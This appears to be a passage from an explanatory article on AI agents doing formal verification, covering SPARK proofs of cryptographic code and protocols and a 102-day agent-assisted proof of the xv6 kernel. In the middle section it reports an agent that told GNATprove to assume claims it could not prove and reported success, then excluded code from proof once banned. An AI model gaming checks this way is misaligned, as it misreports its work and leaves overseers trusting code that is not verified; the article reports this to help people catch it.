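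Three of the projects together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees. One of them, FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, needed about six hours. A junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable version. This is a single comparison, but the difference would matter even if the estimate were several times too high.

For some components, such as AES encryption, the proofs show that the code computes the right result. For the network protocols and the post-quantum encryption schemes, they generally show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as numerical overflows or reads outside an array. This left room for serious mistakes:

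- In the SSH protocol, which encrypts remote logins, the agent swapped two inputs when it derived the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.
- In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof of the absence of run-time errors succeeded, and so did the standard tests for that version. The tests for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

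The agent also cheated by telling GNATprove to assume claims it couldn't prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, it excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describes the same tendency to weaken claims or add unsound assumptions, and recommends that experts check the formal statements. A team that only looks for a "verified" message could easily miss such changes.

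GNATprove also relies on automatic solvers such as Z3, which may have bugs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), researchers had agents build verified programs that check a solver's answers. They report that, for the Rust packages they tested, users of the verification tool Verus no longer had to trust Z3.

### A whole operating system in 102 days

The most ambitious recent example is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to prove properties of the compiled kernel and several programs that run on it. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Isabelle, checked the result.

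| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, including 0.3 million of generated data and models |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, with two researchers directing the agents |
| Boot code and assembly | Assumed correct | Covered |
| Several processor cores | Not covered | Covered |
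| Kernel calls always finish | Proved | Not proved |
| Confidentiality between programs | Proved later | Not proved |

Even if both researchers worked on all 102 days, the total is about seven person-months. They also had tools and hardware models that didn't exist in 2009. When they changed the xv6 code, an agent could repair the proofs within several hours, which makes frequent releases look much more realistic.

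The researchers still did a lot of the thinking. They designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The agents were good at completing proofs but poor at finding useful abstractions, and sometimes spent days adding detail without getting closer to a result.

One theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the command can output only "hello world", unless one of a list of errors occurs. The system could also output nothing, because the theorem doesn't guarantee progress.

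The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a search program. They also found a bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which the proof relies on to describe the hardware. They therefore compared their model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Such tests make the model more credible but can't prove that it matches every real machine.

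A reader can know that the theorem follows from its definitions without reading the 1.6 million lines of proof. But understanding what the theorem means requires reading about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus 21,000 lines for the processor model.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed a serious gap in their proof. Toward the end of the project, they asked an agent whether the work was complete. It replied that the theorem about surviving a crash was empty, because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this earlier in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. Rocq had correctly accepted the proof, since the theorem did follow from that assumption. The final version carries the disk's contents over across reboots.
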